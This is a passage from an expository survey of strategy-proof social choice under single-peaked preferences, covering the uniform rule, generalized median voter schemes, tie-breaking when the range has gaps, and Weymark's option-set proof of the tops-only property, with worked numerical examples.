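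The uniform rule gives each person her peak, subject to a common limit. If the peaks add up to more than the total, each person gets min{peak, λ}, with λ chosen so that the shares add up to the total. If they add up to less, each gets max{peak, μ}, with μ chosen in the same way. Suppose three people divide 10 hours and their peaks are 2, 5 and 9. Then λ = 4 and the shares are 2, 4 and 4. If their peaks are instead 1, 2 and 4, then μ = 3 and the shares are 3, 3 and 4.

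In the first case, the person with peak 5 wants more than 4 hours, but a higher report leaves her share at 4 and a report below 4 lowers it. Under the proportional rule, she would get 3.125 hours by telling the truth and about 3.89 by reporting 7. Sprumont proves that the uniform rule is the only rule that is efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof.

His proof first shows that a person's share depends on her own preference only through its peak. Suppose two preferences with their peak at 5 led to shares of 3 and 4 while the other reports stayed the same. Both preferences rank 4 above 3, so a person whose true preference led to 3 would gain by reporting the other one. The shares cannot lie on opposite sides of 5, because the total of the peaks is the same in both cases and efficiency therefore puts both shares on the same side. Border and Jordan had to use unanimity to rule out outcomes on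 opposite sides of the peak on the line, and their argument was much longer.

Sprumont then shows that each person's share is the median of her peak and two bounds that depend on the other reports. Anonymity and the requirement that the shares add up to the total determine the bounds. He assumes continuous preferences, but Weymark (1999) shows in *Sprumont's characterization of the uniform rule when all single-peaked preferences are admissible* that the theorem holds on any larger domain of single-peaked preferences. Bonifacio (2025) characterises a version of the uniform rule for several commodities in *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences*.

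Efficiency and strategy-proofness alone don't make the whole division tops-only. Suppose person 1 always gets her peak, then either person 2 or person 3 chooses a share from the rest, and the other gets whatever is left. Person 2 chooses first if person 1 prefers 0 hours to 10, and person 3 chooses first otherwise. With peaks of 4, 5 and 6, the shares are (4, 5, 1) if person 2 chooses first and (4, 0, 6) if person 3 does. Person 1 has no reason to lie, because she gets 4 either way, but her preference between 0 and 10 hours decides what the others get. The rule is bossy, meaning that someone can change the outcome without changing her own welfare.

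Sakai and Wakayama (2012), in *Strategy-proofness, tops-only, and the uniform rule*, weaken strategy-proofness to require only that nobody gains by reporting a false preference with the true peak. Every strategy-proof rule meets this condition, and so does every tops-only rule, because such a report does not change its outcome. Sprumont's first step needs only this condition, because the two preferences in that step share a peak. Sakai and Wakayama prove that the uniform rule is the only efficient and envy-free rule that meets the condition, where envy-free means that nobody prefers another person's share to her own.

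The example with peaks of 2, 5 and 9 shows why. Suppose the person with peak 5 got only 3 hours instead of 4. Now give her a preference with the same peak that ranks every share above 3 as better than 3. Her share is still 3, so envy-freeness requires that nobody get more than 3. The person with peak 2 gets at most 2, so the shares add up to at most 8 instead of 10. The same argument shows that nobody can get less than under the uniform rule, so everyone gets exactly their uniform share. Anonymity could not replace envy-freeness here, because the proportional rule is efficient, anonymous and tops-only, and so meets the weaker condition too.

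### Coalition systems on a grid

In *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (1993), Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti returned to collective choices in several dimensions. They took the alternatives to be the points of a finite grid and extended single-peakedness to it. As Peleg and Sudhölter restate the definitions in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness* (1999), a voter has one best point α, and she prefers β to γ whenever β lies on a shortest path along the grid from α to γ, or equivalently in the box with opposite corners α and γ. If her peak is (4, 4), she must prefer (5, 6) to (7, 6) and to (5, 9), but she may rank (5, 6) and (6, 5) either way.

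This definition excludes the interaction that led to dictatorship above. The point (2, 2) lies in the box between (2, 8) and (2.6, 2), so a voter with her peak at (2, 8) must prefer (2, 2) to (2.6, 2).

A left-coalition system lists, for each point x in one dimension, the groups of voters that can keep the outcome at or below x. These groups "win" at x. If a group wins at x, it also wins at every higher point, and every group that contains it wins at x too. At the top of the scale every group wins, even the empty one. The outcome is the lowest x at which the voters with peaks at or below x form a winning group. A generalized median voter scheme applies one such system in each dimension.

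In one dimension these schemes are Moulin's min–max rules, and S wins at x exactly when a_S ≤ x. The two-voter example with a_∅ = 10, a_1 = 3, a_2 = 7 and a_12 = 0 gives the following system on the grid from 0 to 10.

| Point x | Groups that win at x |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | both voters together |
| 3 to 6 | voter 1 alone, both together |
| 7 to 9 | voter 1 alone, voter 2 alone, both together |
| 10 | every group, including the empty one |

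When voter 1's peak is 2 and voter 2's is 9, neither peak is at or below 1. Voter 1's peak is at or below 2, but she does not win alone at 2. She first wins alone at 3, so the outcome is 3. If the voters swap peaks, voter 2's peak is the only one at or below each point from 2 to 8. She first wins alone at 7, so the outcome is 7. Both results agree with the min–max formula.

Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti prove that every onto strategy-proof rule on this domain is a generalized median voter scheme. Such a scheme uses only peaks, so the theorem gives both the tops-only property and the decomposition into dimensions. For the coalition systems, onto-ness requires that at every level below the top of the scale, the group of all voters wins and the empty group does not. On a scale from 0 to 10, this is the condition a_N = 0 and a_∅ = 10 that makes a min–max rule onto. A rule that always selects 5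 violates the requirement, because in its coalition system no group wins below 5 and every group wins from 5 upwards.

Without onto-ness the theorem would be false, since the majority choice between 0 and 10 is strategy-proof but not tops-only.

In *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges*, Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998) give a short proof of the corresponding theorem for continuous quantities, starting from Border and Jordan's result for separable preferences. The proof considers a voter with peak p who replaces a separable preference with another single-peaked preference with the same peak, moving the outcome from x to y.

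- If x lies in the box between p and y, the new preference ranks x above y, so a voter who holds it gains by reporting the separable one.
- If x lies outside that box, some separable preference with its peak at p ranks y above x. A voter who holds it gets x by telling the truth, because the rule uses only the peaks of separable preferences, and she gets y by reporting the new preference.

The rule is manipulable in both cases, so the outcome cannot move.

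Groups also cannot manipulate min–max rules on a line, but they may be able to manipulate schemes in several dimensions. In an example from Peleg and Sudhölter, three voters decide three yes-or-no issues by majority. Each voter gains 4 if her own issue passes, and loses 1 and 2 if the other two pass. If all vote truthfully, nothing passes and everyone gets 0. If all agree to vote yes on everything, everyone gets 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. But voters 1 and 2, who each lose 2 from the third issue, can break the agreement by voting that issue down, and get 3 each. Peleg and Sudhölter prove that truthful voting under any generalized median voter scheme is coalition-proof, which means roughly that a group can improve on it only through agreements that some of its own members would want to break.

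### When some combinations are not feasible

Border and Jordan left open what happens when the rule cannot reach every point, for instance because of a budget. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa answer part of this question. They let the set Z of feasible outcomes be any compact (closed and bounded) set in two or more dimensions that is the closure of its interior, so it has no isolated points or thin strands. They also assume that every voter's peak lies in Z. They prove that a rule onto Z is strategy-proof exactly when it is a generalized median voter scheme that always selects a feasible point.

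The outcome can be infeasible because the scheme decides each dimension separately. Suppose a town has 8 to spend on parks and libraries together, and three voters have peaks at (5, 2), (4, 2) and (2, 5). If the town takes the median peak for parks and the highest peak for libraries, the outcome is (4, 5), which costs 9. Voters 1 and 2 support at least 4 for parks, and only voter 3 supports at least 5 for libraries. No voter supports both amounts, so the outcome can exceed the budget even though each voter's peak is within it.

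When the town chooses the median peak for each good, a majority wants at least the chosen amount for parks, and a majority wants at least the chosen amount for libraries. Any two majorities share at least one voter, and her peak includes at least as much of both goods as the outcome does. Her peak is affordable, so the outcome is too. More generally, if n voters decide on m goods under one budget, and a good gets a given amount only if at least Q voters want at least that much, the outcome is always feasible when mQ > (m − 1)n. For three voters and three goods, this requires Q = 3, so the town has to take the lowest peak for every good.

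The general condition, called the intersection property, covers feasible sets of other shapes. It applies to every infeasible point y in the smallest box around Z and every finite list of feasible points. Each listed point z is assigned a union of groups, one group for each dimension in which z differs from y. If z is below y in that dimension, the group must be able to hold the outcome at or above y there. If z is above y, the group must be able to hold it at or below y. The property requires that, for every choice of such groups, at least one member belongs to all the unions.

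To see why this prevents the scheme from selecting y, suppose it does select y, and let the list consist of the voters' own peaks. In each dimension, the voters with peaks at or above y can keep the outcome at or above y, and those with peaks at or below y can keep it at or below y. If we choose these groups, the common member belongs to the union for her own peak. In some dimension, her peak is then either below y and also at or above it, or above y and also at or below it, which is impossible.

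Serizawa and Weymark (2025), in *Boundedness of the range of a strategy-proof social choice function*, show that the theorem does not need to assume a compact range if voters may want an unlimited amount of a good. The rule must still select a finite amount. For one good, let y be the outcome at some profile, and let the voters switch one at a time to the preference for as much as possible. No switch can lower the outcome, because the voter would then do better with her old report. The outcome after all have switched is therefore at least y. Since y could be any point in the range, this outcome is the highest in the range, and the range is bounded. Earlier results show that it is also closed. The rule cannot be efficient in the usual sense, because when everyone wants as much as possible, they all prefer a larger amount to whatever finite amount it selects.

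### Single-peakedness without a line

Nehring and Puppe, in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice*, extend the theorem to any finite set of alternatives that a list of yes-or-no properties can describe. An alternative y is between x and z if it has every property that x and z share. A preference is single-peaked if the voter prefers y to z whenever y is between her peak and z. On a line, where the properties have the form "at or below 4" and "above 4", this is the usual definition. The definition also covers grids and trees.

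They prove that if the domain contains enough of these preferences, every onto strategy-proof rule uses only peaks and decides each property by its own system of winning groups. The domain contains enough if it meets two conditions. First, for any x and y with nothing between them, some admissible preference ranks x first and y second. Second, if y is not between x and z, some admissible preference has its peak at x and ranks z above y. The second condition guarantees the kind of preference that Barberà, Massó and Serizawa used in their proof when x lay outside the box.

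Even the domain of all strict rankings fits this framework if the properties are "is x" and "is not x" for each alternative x. No alternative is then between two others, so every ranking counts as single-peaked. But separate decisions on these properties can contradict one another. If three voters have different peaks among three alternatives, a majority rejects each alternative and none is left. Nehring and Puppe exclude such contradictions with a simpler intersection property. Whenever a set of properties is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one is dropped, any winning groups for those properties, one for each property, must have a common member. With three or more alternatives and no restriction on rankings, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that only dictatorial rules satisfy the intersection property.

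## 1994 to 1997: how the range of outcomes decides whether the property holds

Majority voting between 0 and 10, where an indifferent voter counts as voting for 0, is strategy-proof but not tops-only. If three voters have peaks at 0, 5 and 10, the voters at 0 and 10 each vote for their own peak, so the voter at 5 decides. The outcome is 10 if she prefers 10 to 0, and 0 otherwise, although her peak is 5 in both cases.

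This can happen in practice. For example, a town may want a swimming pool of about 35 metres when builders offer only 25 and 50. Moulin's rules cannot exclude the lengths in between. As Massó and Moreno de Barreda point out, the town must therefore either ask voters for more than their peaks or accept a rule that someone can manipulate.

### Gaps in the range and ties between their edges

The majority rule depends only on each voter's best points in the range {0, 10}, which may be 0, 10 or both. It therefore still satisfies the definition of the tops-only property that Weymark used in 2004, which refers to the best points within the range.

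A rule can violate both definitions if it treats some indifferent voters differently from others. Suppose voter 1 alone chooses between 0 and 10. If she is indifferent between them, the rule selects 0 if she prefers 1 to 9, and 10 otherwise. She has no reason to lie, because she gets her preferred outcome whenever she has one. Now consider two preferences that both have a peak at 5 and rank 0 and 10 equally. They have the same peak and the same best points in the range, but they lead to different outcomes if one ranks 1 above 9 and the other ranks 9 above 1, even though the rule never selects either point.

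Berga and Moreno (2007), in *Strategic Requirements with Indifference*, give an example with more voters. Voters who are indifferent between 0 and 10 abstain, and the rest choose between the two by majority, with ties going to 0. If all voters are indifferent, the rule selects 0 if more of them have peaks at or below 5 than above it, and 10 otherwise. With three indifferent voters whose peaks are 4, 4 and 6, the outcome is 0. If one of the voters at 4 instead reports an indifferent preference with a peak at 6, the outcome becomes 10. Nobody gains from such a change, since everyone is indifferent between the two outcomes.

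Both examples need voters who are indifferent between the edges of the gap. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz, 2023) excludes indifference. When all voters in its model have single-peaked preferences, each has exactly one best point in the range, and every strategy-proof rule is a generalized median of those points.

When the alternatives form an interval, excluding indifference rules out every continuous preference with its peak strictly inside the interval, because such a preference always contains ties. A voter with this kind of preference prefers some point just below her peak to 10. As the outcome moves from her peak up to 10, her satisfaction falls continuously from above its level at that point to below it, so she is indifferent between that point and some outcome along the way. A theorem about all continuous single-peaked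 preferences must therefore allow for indifference.

### All strategy-proof rules for one public good

In *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions* (1991, published 1994), Barberà and Jackson set out to describe every strategy-proof rule, including those with gaps in their range. In their description, the range is closed, the rule is tops-only when nobody has a tie for best point in the range, and a tie-breaking method covers the remaining profiles.

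To see why the range must be closed, suppose it came arbitrarily close to some point x without containing x. Let every voter rank outcomes by their distance from x, and let y be the outcome. The range then contains some point z that is closer to x than y is. Start from a profile that gives z and let the voters switch, one at a time, to ranking by distance from x. No switch can move the outcome further from x, because the voter would then do better with her old report. After the last switch the outcome is y, so y must be at least as close to x as z is, which contradicts the choice of z.

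When the range is closed, every voter has a best point in it. If her peak lies in a gap in the range, her best point is whichever edge of the gap she prefers, and both edges are best if she is indifferent between them.

Barberà and Jackson then consider profiles in which every voter has a single best point in the range. As Weymark summarises their theorem, a strategy-proof rule is tops-only on these profiles, where a voter's top is her best point in the range. The rule has Moulin's min–max form, with these tops replacing the voters' peaks and with parameters that belong to the range. The formula always selects one of its inputs, so the outcome never falls into a gap in the range.

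For example, take the two-voter rule with a_∅ = 10, a_1 = 3, a_2 = 7 and a_12 = 0, and remove the points between 3 and 7 from its range. Write q_1 and q_2 for the voters' best points in [0, 3] ∪ [7, 10]. The outcome is

min{10, max{q_1, 3}, max{q_2, 7}, max{q_1, q_2}}.

Suppose voter 1's peak is 5 and voter 2's is 9. If voter 1 prefers 3 to 7, then q_1 = 3 and the values are 10, 3, 9 and 9, so the outcome is 3. If she prefers 7 to 3, then q_1 = 7 and the values are 10, 7, 9 and 9, so the outcome is 7. When all points were available, her peak of 5 gave the outcome 5 regardless of how she ranked 3 and 7.

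In this example, voter 1 decides which side of the gap the outcome falls on. If q_1 is 3 or less, the second value is 3, so the outcome cannot be higher than 3. If q_1 is 7 or more, all four values are at least 7. Voter 2 affects only where the outcome falls on the side voter 1 has chosen.

### How a rule may break ties

Suppose voter 1 is indifferent between 3 and 7. The formula gives 3 if we set q_1 = 3 and 7 if we set q_1 = 7, so the rule must specify which value to use. If voter 2 is indifferent instead, the choice of q_2 doesn't affect the outcome. With q_1 = 2, for instance, the outcome is 3 whether q_2 is 3 or 7.

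Barberà and Jackson treat an indifferent voter as if she strictly preferred one of the two edges. Hellwig (2021), in *Social Choice in Large Populations with Single-Peaked Preferences*, distinguishes two ways of choosing that edge. Under simple tie-breaking, the choice depends only on the indifferent voter's own preference, while under contingent tie-breaking it may also depend on everyone else's.

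Simple tie-breaking always leaves the rule strategy-proof. The other voters face the same min–max rule, with a fixed number in place of the indifferent voter's report. The indifferent voter gets the best outcome she could obtain if she slightly preferred one of her two favourite outcomes to the other, so no other report can give her something she likes better.

Some strategy-proof rules need contingent tie-breaking. Under Berga and Moreno's rule with three voters, the outcome is 10 when one voter prefers 10 to 0 and the other two are indifferent. A majority rule can reproduce this only by counting at least one indifferent voter as a vote for 10. If the first voter prefers 0 instead, the outcome is 0, so at least one of the same two voters must count as a vote for 0. Simple tie-breaking would therefore have to give these two voters opposite votes. The same argument applies to every pair, but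 three voters cannot all have different votes when only two votes are possible.

With contingent tie-breaking, however, the min–max formula covers every profile. Hellwig's version assigns each indifferent voter the edge closer to the outcome. Hellwig notes that Barberà and Jackson also use this assignment, though somewhat differently because they study manipulation by individuals. With finitely many voters, a short argument shows why the assignment never changes the outcome.

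Suppose the outcome is z, and a voter is indifferent between the edges x and y of a gap in the range, with z ≤ x < y. If we replace her preference with one that has its peak at x and ranks z above y, the new outcome w must be at least as good as z under the new preference, or she would gain by reporting her old one. So w lies in [z, x], because every other point in the range is worse than z under the new preference. Under her old preference, every point in (z, x] is better than z, so if w were one of those points, she would gain by reporting the new preference. Therefore w = z. The same argument works in reverse if z lies above the gap. After we have replaced every indifferent voter's preference in this way, each voter has one best point in the range, and the min–max formula gives z.

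This shows that every outcome of a strategy-proof rule comes from the formula with some choice of edges, but we have to know the outcome before we can choose them. It doesn't tell us how to construct a strategy-proof rule, and many ways of choosing edges allow manipulation. In the example with a gap from 3 to 7, a rule that selects whichever edge voter 2 prefers when voter 1 is indifferent is strategy-proof. If the rule selected the edge voter 2 likes less, he would lie about which one he prefers.

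A voter may also gain by pretending to be indifferent. Suppose two voters choose between 0 and 10, and the rule selects 10 if both prefer it or if voter 1 is indifferent, and 0 otherwise. If voter 1 prefers 10 and voter 2 prefers 0, voter 1 can change the outcome from 0 to 10 by falsely reporting indifference. With only two outcomes, a rule can therefore break a voter's tie freely only when she could bring about either outcome by reporting a strict preference. If all her strict preferences lead to the same outcome, any report of indifference must lead to it too. These conditions must hold for every voter at every profile.

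Barberà and Jackson do not fully specify which tie-breaking rules meet such conditions. Massó and Moreno de Barreda call the characterisation "open" for this reason. Berga and Moreno also wrote in 2007 that no closed characterisation existed for rules with gaps in their range.

Ties also matter for manipulation by groups. Suppose three voters choose between 0 and 10 by majority. One prefers 0, one prefers 10, and one is indifferent. Whichever outcome is chosen, the voter who prefers the other can get it with the indifferent voter's help. The usual definition of group strategy-proofness does not count this as manipulation, because it requires every member of the group to gain. Hellwig notes that in a large population, only constant rules would satisfy a stricter definition that also counts groups in which some members gain and the rest don't lose.

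### Rules with gaps as a series of votes

Hellwig also shows how to carry out such rules. The model has a continuum of voters, so no single voter can affect the outcome and every anonymous rule is strategy-proof. Hellwig therefore studies group strategy-proofness. If no voter is indifferent between two outcomes, an anonymous rule with finitely many outcomes is group strategy-proof only if it works as a series of votes between neighbouring outcomes.

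Suppose the range is {0, 4, 10}. Moving up from 0 to 4 requires the support of 40 per cent of voters, and moving up from 4 to 10 requires 60 per cent. The outcome is the lowest point at which the move up fails. If 70 per cent want to move up from 0 and 50 per cent want to move up from 4, the outcome is 4.

Moulin's phantoms help explain why the required share of support must never fall as the outcome rises. Thresholds of 40 and 60 per cent correspond to adding as many phantoms as there are real voters, with 40 per cent of the phantoms at 0, 20 per cent at 4 and 40 per cent at 10. In the example, 30 per cent of the real voters want 0, 20 per cent want 4 and 50 per cent want 10. The combined population therefore has 35 per cent at 0, 20 per cent at 4 and 45 per cent at 10, so the median is 4. The share of phantoms at 4 is the difference between the two thresholds, which would be negative if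 the second threshold were lower than the first.

When some voters are indifferent, one vote at each gap may not provide enough information. If we ask who wants to move up from 0 to 4, voters who prefer 0 and voters who are indifferent both say no. A second vote, on who wants to move down from 4 to 0, separates the two groups, and the rule can then break the ties.

### Several public goods

Barberà and Jackson extended their characterisation from one public good to any number by using a theorem from Zhou's *Impossibility of strategy-proof mechanisms for economies with pure public goods* (1991). In this setting, each voter has a continuous preference with an ideal point, and prefers a mixture of two equally good alternatives to either one. Unlike the separable preferences in Border and Jordan's positive result, these preferences allow the amount of one good to affect how much of another the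 voter wants. Zhou's theorem implies that the range of any non-dictatorial strategy-proof rule has at most one dimension, so all its outcomes lie on a straight line.

On a straight line, each of these preferences is single-peaked. If two points on the line were both best, a point between them would be better than either. The characterisation for one good then applies to the points on the line, including the need to break ties if the range has gaps. The rules it describes, together with the dictatorial rules, are all the strategy-proof rules for several public goods.

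For example, suppose three voters decide how a town divides a fixed budget of 10, which it must spend in full, between parks and libraries. An outcome has the form (t, 10 − t), where t is the amount for parks, and the rule takes the median of the voters' best values of t. One voter's ideal point is (8, 6), which costs more than 10. If her utility is −(x₁ − 8)² − (x₂ − 6)², her best value of t is 6. If she cares three times as much about parks, so that her utility is −3(x₁ − 8)² − (x₂ − 6)², her best value is 7. If the other voters' best values are 2 and 9, the outcome is (6, 4) in the first case and (7, 3) in the second.

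The range in this example has no gaps, but the rule still depends on more than the voters' ideal points. It is tops-only if a voter's top is the best point within the range, but not if it is the best point among all alternatives. With one good, a strategy-proof rule that uses the voters' best points in its range can satisfy one definition but not the other only if the range has a gap. With several goods, voters who share an ideal point outside the range can have different best points inside it. The rule is also inefficient, because if all three voters have the ideal point (8, 6), they all prefer it to anything the rule can select.

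### An interval range, or continuity, in place of the tops-only assumption

For one public good, if the range is an interval, each voter has exactly one best point in it, and her peak determines that point. Ties therefore cannot occur, so every profile belongs to the class on which Barberà and Jackson proved the tops-only property, and the rule is tops-only under both definitions.

In his 1995 survey of strategy-proofness, Sprumont states that if voters may report any single-peaked preference on a closed interval, the strategy-proof rules whose range is an interval are all tops-only and are exactly the min–max rules. His proof of this characterisation draws on work by Stephen Ching that had circulated since 1992.

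The published version of *Strategy-proofness and "median voters"* (Ching, 1997) assumes continuity instead of Moulin's restriction to peaks. Continuity means roughly that a small change in preferences cannot cause a jump in the outcome. For continuous single-peaked preferences over the level of one public good, the paper proves that a rule is strategy-proof and continuous exactly when it is what Ching calls an augmented median-voter solution, which is another form of a min–max rule.

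The majority choice between 0 and 10 is not continuous. If the deciding voter's preference changes gradually from slightly favouring 0 to slightly favouring 10, the outcome jumps from 0 to 10.

More generally, a continuous rule cannot have a gap in its range, because we can gradually turn any continuous single-peaked preference into any other. We first blend the voter's utility function into one that decreases with distance from her peak, and her peak stays fixed throughout this step. We then slide the peak to its new position and blend the distance-based function into the new utility function. Doing this for one voter after another takes us from a profile with the outcome 0 to a profile with the outcome 10, and because the rule is continuous, the outcome must pass through every point in between.

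Conversely, every min–max rule is continuous. A small change in a continuous single-peaked preference moves its peak only slightly, and the outcome never moves further than the peak does.

Ching's formula is the median with phantoms that depend on the order of the peaks. The n + 1 phantoms are Moulin's parameters for the empty group, the voter with the lowest peak, the two voters with the lowest peaks, and so on up to the whole electorate.

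For the two-voter rule with a_1 = 3 and a_2 = 7, with all of [0, 10] available again, the three selected parameters are 0, 10, and either 3 or 7, depending on the order of the peaks.

| Peaks of voters 1 and 2 | Voter with the lowest peak | Selected parameters | All five numbers in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 9 | voter 1 | 10, 3, 0 | 0, 2, 3, 9, 10 | 3 |
| 9 and 2 | voter 2 | 10, 7, 0 | 0, 2, 7, 9, 10 | 7 |
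| 4 and 6 | voter 1 | 10, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 10 | 4 |
| 6 and 4 | voter 2 | 10, 7, 0 | 0, 4, 6, 7, 10 | 6 |

If both peaks are 5, either order is possible, so the five numbers are either 0, 3, 5, 5 and 10 or 0, 5, 5, 7 and 10. The median is 5 in both cases. When both peaks lie between 3 and 7, voter 1 always gets her peak. This is the same advantage that let her choose the side when those points were missing.

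### Non-bossiness

Berga and Moreno applied the idea of bossiness to public goods and found another condition that excludes gaps. In their version, a rule is non-bossy if, whenever a voter changes the outcome by changing her report, she is not indifferent between the old and new outcomes under her original preference.

The majority choice between 0 and 10 is bossy. If one voter prefers 0, another prefers 10, and the third is indifferent, the rule counts the third as voting for 0. She can change the outcome to 10 by claiming her peak is 10, which leaves her equally well off.

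Berga and Moreno prove that, for continuous single-peaked preferences on [0, 1], a strategy-proof rule is non-bossy exactly when its range is an interval. To show that the range of a non-bossy rule has no gaps, they suppose that it contains x and y but nothing between them. They then take a preference W that has its peak between x and y and ranks the two equally, so both are its best points in the range.

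If one voter switches to W at a profile that gives x, the new outcome must be x or y, because she could still get x with her old report. It cannot be y, because her old report would then change it to x without affecting her welfare under W. So the outcome is still x, and it remains x as the other voters switch to W. By the same argument, if we start from a profile that gives y, the outcome remains y. But both sequences end at the same profile, where every voter reports W, and a rule can give only one outcome there.

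For the converse, take a strategy-proof rule whose range is an interval. It must be a min–max rule. Suppose a voter changes the outcome from x to a higher point y that she likes equally well. Her peak must lie between x and y. Since min–max rules are uncompromising, any report at or above x would leave the outcome at x, so her new report must be below x. But lowering a report never raises the outcome of a min–max rule, so she cannot have moved it up to y. The case where y is lower than x is similar.

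A weaker condition, weak non-bossiness, helps distinguish gaps from arbitrary tie-breaking. It applies only when a voter changes her preference and is indifferent between the old and new outcomes under both preferences, and it then requires the two outcomes to be the same. The majority rule that counts all indifferent voters as votes for 0 meets this condition despite the gap in its range, but Berga and Moreno's rule that breaks ties by the voters' peaks violates it.

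Berga and Moreno also show that the strategy-proof and weakly non-bossy rules are exactly those that satisfy Maskin monotonicity. This condition requires the outcome to stay the same when a voter's preference changes, as long as every alternative that was no better for her than the outcome is still no better. A rule must satisfy it for there to be a game whose Nash equilibria always give the outcomes that the rule prescribes.

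### Which conditions are equivalent, and for which preferences

For a strategy-proof rule on a closed interval with all continuous single-peaked preferences allowed, five conditions are equivalent: an interval range, the tops-only property, continuity, non-bossiness and the min–max form. The results behind these equivalences apply to slightly different domains.

| Equivalence for strategy-proof rules | Source | Domain |
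|---|---|---|
| interval range and tops-only | Weymark (2011) | all single-peaked preferences on any set of at least two points on the line |
| interval range and min–max form | Sprumont (1995) | single-peaked preferences on a closed interval |
| continuity and min–max form | Ching (1997) | continuous single-peaked preferences for the level of one public good |
| non-bossiness and interval range | Berga and Moreno (2007) | continuous single-peaked preferences on [0, 1] |

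On Weymark's domain, a range is an interval if it includes every available alternative between any two of its outcomes. If only whole numbers are available, {3, 4, 5} is an interval, but {3, 5} is not because it omits 4. Berga and Moreno note that their proofs also adapt to finite sets and to the whole real line.

If "tops-only" is defined by voters' best points within the range, the majority choice between 0 and 10 satisfies the definition, so the first equivalence in the table would fail.

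The equivalences also require a large enough domain. If voters rank all points by distance from their peaks, two voters with the same peak never prefer different edges of a gap, so a strategy-proof rule is tops-only even if its range has a gap.

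## 2004 to 2011: Weymark's general proof, step by step

By the late 1990s, economists had proved for several domains that strategy-proofness implies the tops-only property if the range is suitable. In his 1995 survey, Sprumont called this a key step in many papers, but complained that "the proofs remain model specific and are often quite complicated". Weymark quoted the complaint in a 2004 working paper and proposed a proof method that works on many domains. He published the final version in 2008.

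The paper's first application is to single-peaked preferences on a line. The assumptions are that the rule is strategy-proof, that every voter may report any single-peaked preference, and that the rule's range is an interval. The proof concerns the outcomes that some voters can still achieve after others have reported.

### Option sets

Suppose the members of a group H report the preferences R_H. The option set of the other voters contains every outcome that they can still bring about:

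O(R_H) = {f(R_H, Q) : Q is any list of reports by the voters outside H}.

For example, under the median rule with three voters, if two voters report 2 and 9, the third voter's option set is [2, 9]. If we fix only the report of 2, the other two voters can obtain any point in [0, 10] by both reporting it.

Barberà, in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*, restates strategy-proofness as the requirement that every voter always gets a best point in her option set. The mean of the peaks fails this test. If the other two voters report 2 and 4, the third voter's option set is [2, 16/3]. If her peak is 9, her best point in that set is 16/3, but a truthful report gives her 5.

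Two voters with the same peak can have different best points in a closed option set only if the set has a gap around that peak. The earlier rule, which selects the lowest peak if voter 1 prefers 0 to 10 and the highest peak otherwise, can produce such a gap. If the other peaks are 2 and 9, voter 1's option set is [0, 2] ∪ [9, 10]. If her own peak is 4, her best point in this set may be either 2 or 9.

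Voter 1 can manipulate this rule because it does not always give her that best point. If we changed the rule so that it did, someone else could manipulate it. Suppose voter 1 prefers 3 to 9 and 9 to 2. Under the changed rule, the outcome is 9 when everyone reports truthfully. If the voter at 2 reports 3 instead, voter 1's option set becomes [0, 3] ∪ [9, 10] and the outcome is 3, which the voter at 2 prefers to 9. Weymark's proof shows that a gap in an option set always lets someone manipulate the rule, provided the range has no gap.

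Weymark traces option sets to Gilbert Laffond's doctoral thesis of 1980, a 1981 paper by Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein, and a 1983 paper by Barberà. Border and Jordan also used them, calling them "manipulation sets". But Barberà and Peleg popularized the method in *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences* (1990). They used it to prove that if voters may report any continuous preference, every non-dictatorial rule with more than two outcomes is manipulable.

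The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not imply this result when there are infinitely many alternatives, because the manipulations it guarantees might require discontinuous preferences. Weymark considers Barberà and Peleg's paper largely responsible for reviving interest in strategy-proofness in the 1990s. Bordes, Laffond and Le Breton (2012), in *Euclidean Preferences, Option Sets and Strategy Proofness*, quote Zhou praising the technique for requiring neither Arrow's theorem nor any monotonicity argument.

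### Agreement among voters and closed option sets

Weymark starts with facts that hold for any strategy-proof rule if all voters have the same set of admissible preferences. Most of these facts don't depend on single-peakedness.

Every admissible preference R has a best outcome in the range, namely the outcome when everyone reports R. As in the proof that the range is closed, switching voters to R one at a time never makes the outcome worse according to R. This argument uses the common domain, since every voter must be able to report R.

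If all voters have the same unique best outcome x in the range, the rule selects x. The proof that every onto strategy-proof rule is unanimous also shows this, if we replace the best alternative overall with the best outcome in the range.

The same fact applies to option sets. Once we fix the reports of a group H, the remaining voters face a strategy-proof rule whose range is their option set. If they agree on a unique best point in that set, the rule selects it.

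If the members of H all have x as their unique best outcome in the range, then x belongs to the other voters' option set, because those voters can bring x about by reporting a preference that also puts x first. This step also requires that the voters outside H be able to report the same preferences as those inside it.

Finally, option sets are closed. The proof that a strategy-proof rule on the line has a closed range also applies to the rule that the remaining voters face. It requires every point in the closure of the range to be the unique best point of some admissible continuous preference. On the line, preferences that rank outcomes by distance from the peak meet this requirement.

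In some economically important domains, some alternatives can never be a voter's unique favorite. This happens when voters rank lotteries over at least three prizes by expected utility. If a lottery mixes several prizes, getting the best of them for certain is at least as good as the lottery. The argument for closed option sets therefore does not apply if every lottery is a possible outcome.

### Lemma 1: when a group agrees on its best point

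In Lemma 1, Weymark shows that if all members of a group have the same best point in the range, the other voters' option set doesn't depend on how the group's members rank the remaining alternatives.

Suppose 4 is in the range and voter 1 has two possible preferences, R and R′, that both peak at 4. Suppose also that the other voters can obtain 8 if she reports R, but not if she reports R′. If she reports R′, they can still obtain 4, since it is her best point. Their option set after R′ is closed, so it has a largest point below 8, say 6.

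Now let all the other voters report the same preference R*, which has its peak at 8 and ranks 6 above every point beyond 8 that they can reach when voter 1 reports R′. Such a preference exists because the option set under R′ is closed and does not contain 8, so the nearest reachable point above 8, if there is one, lies some distance away. If voter 1 reports R, the others can obtain their peak, so the outcome is 8. If she reports R′, their best reachable point is 6, so the outcome is 6. Her own peak is 4, so she prefers 6 to 8. If her true preference is R, she can therefore gain by reporting R′.

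The rule would therefore be manipulable, so the two option sets must be the same. The general argument replaces 4, 8 and 6 with any points x, y and z with x ≤ z < y, or with their mirror images. If the group has several members, we change their preferences one at a time. All members agree on x at every step, so x remains available to the others.

The lemma uses a domain that is large enough to contain R* and common to all voters, so everyone outside the group can report R*. Because the range is an interval, each voter has only one best point in it.

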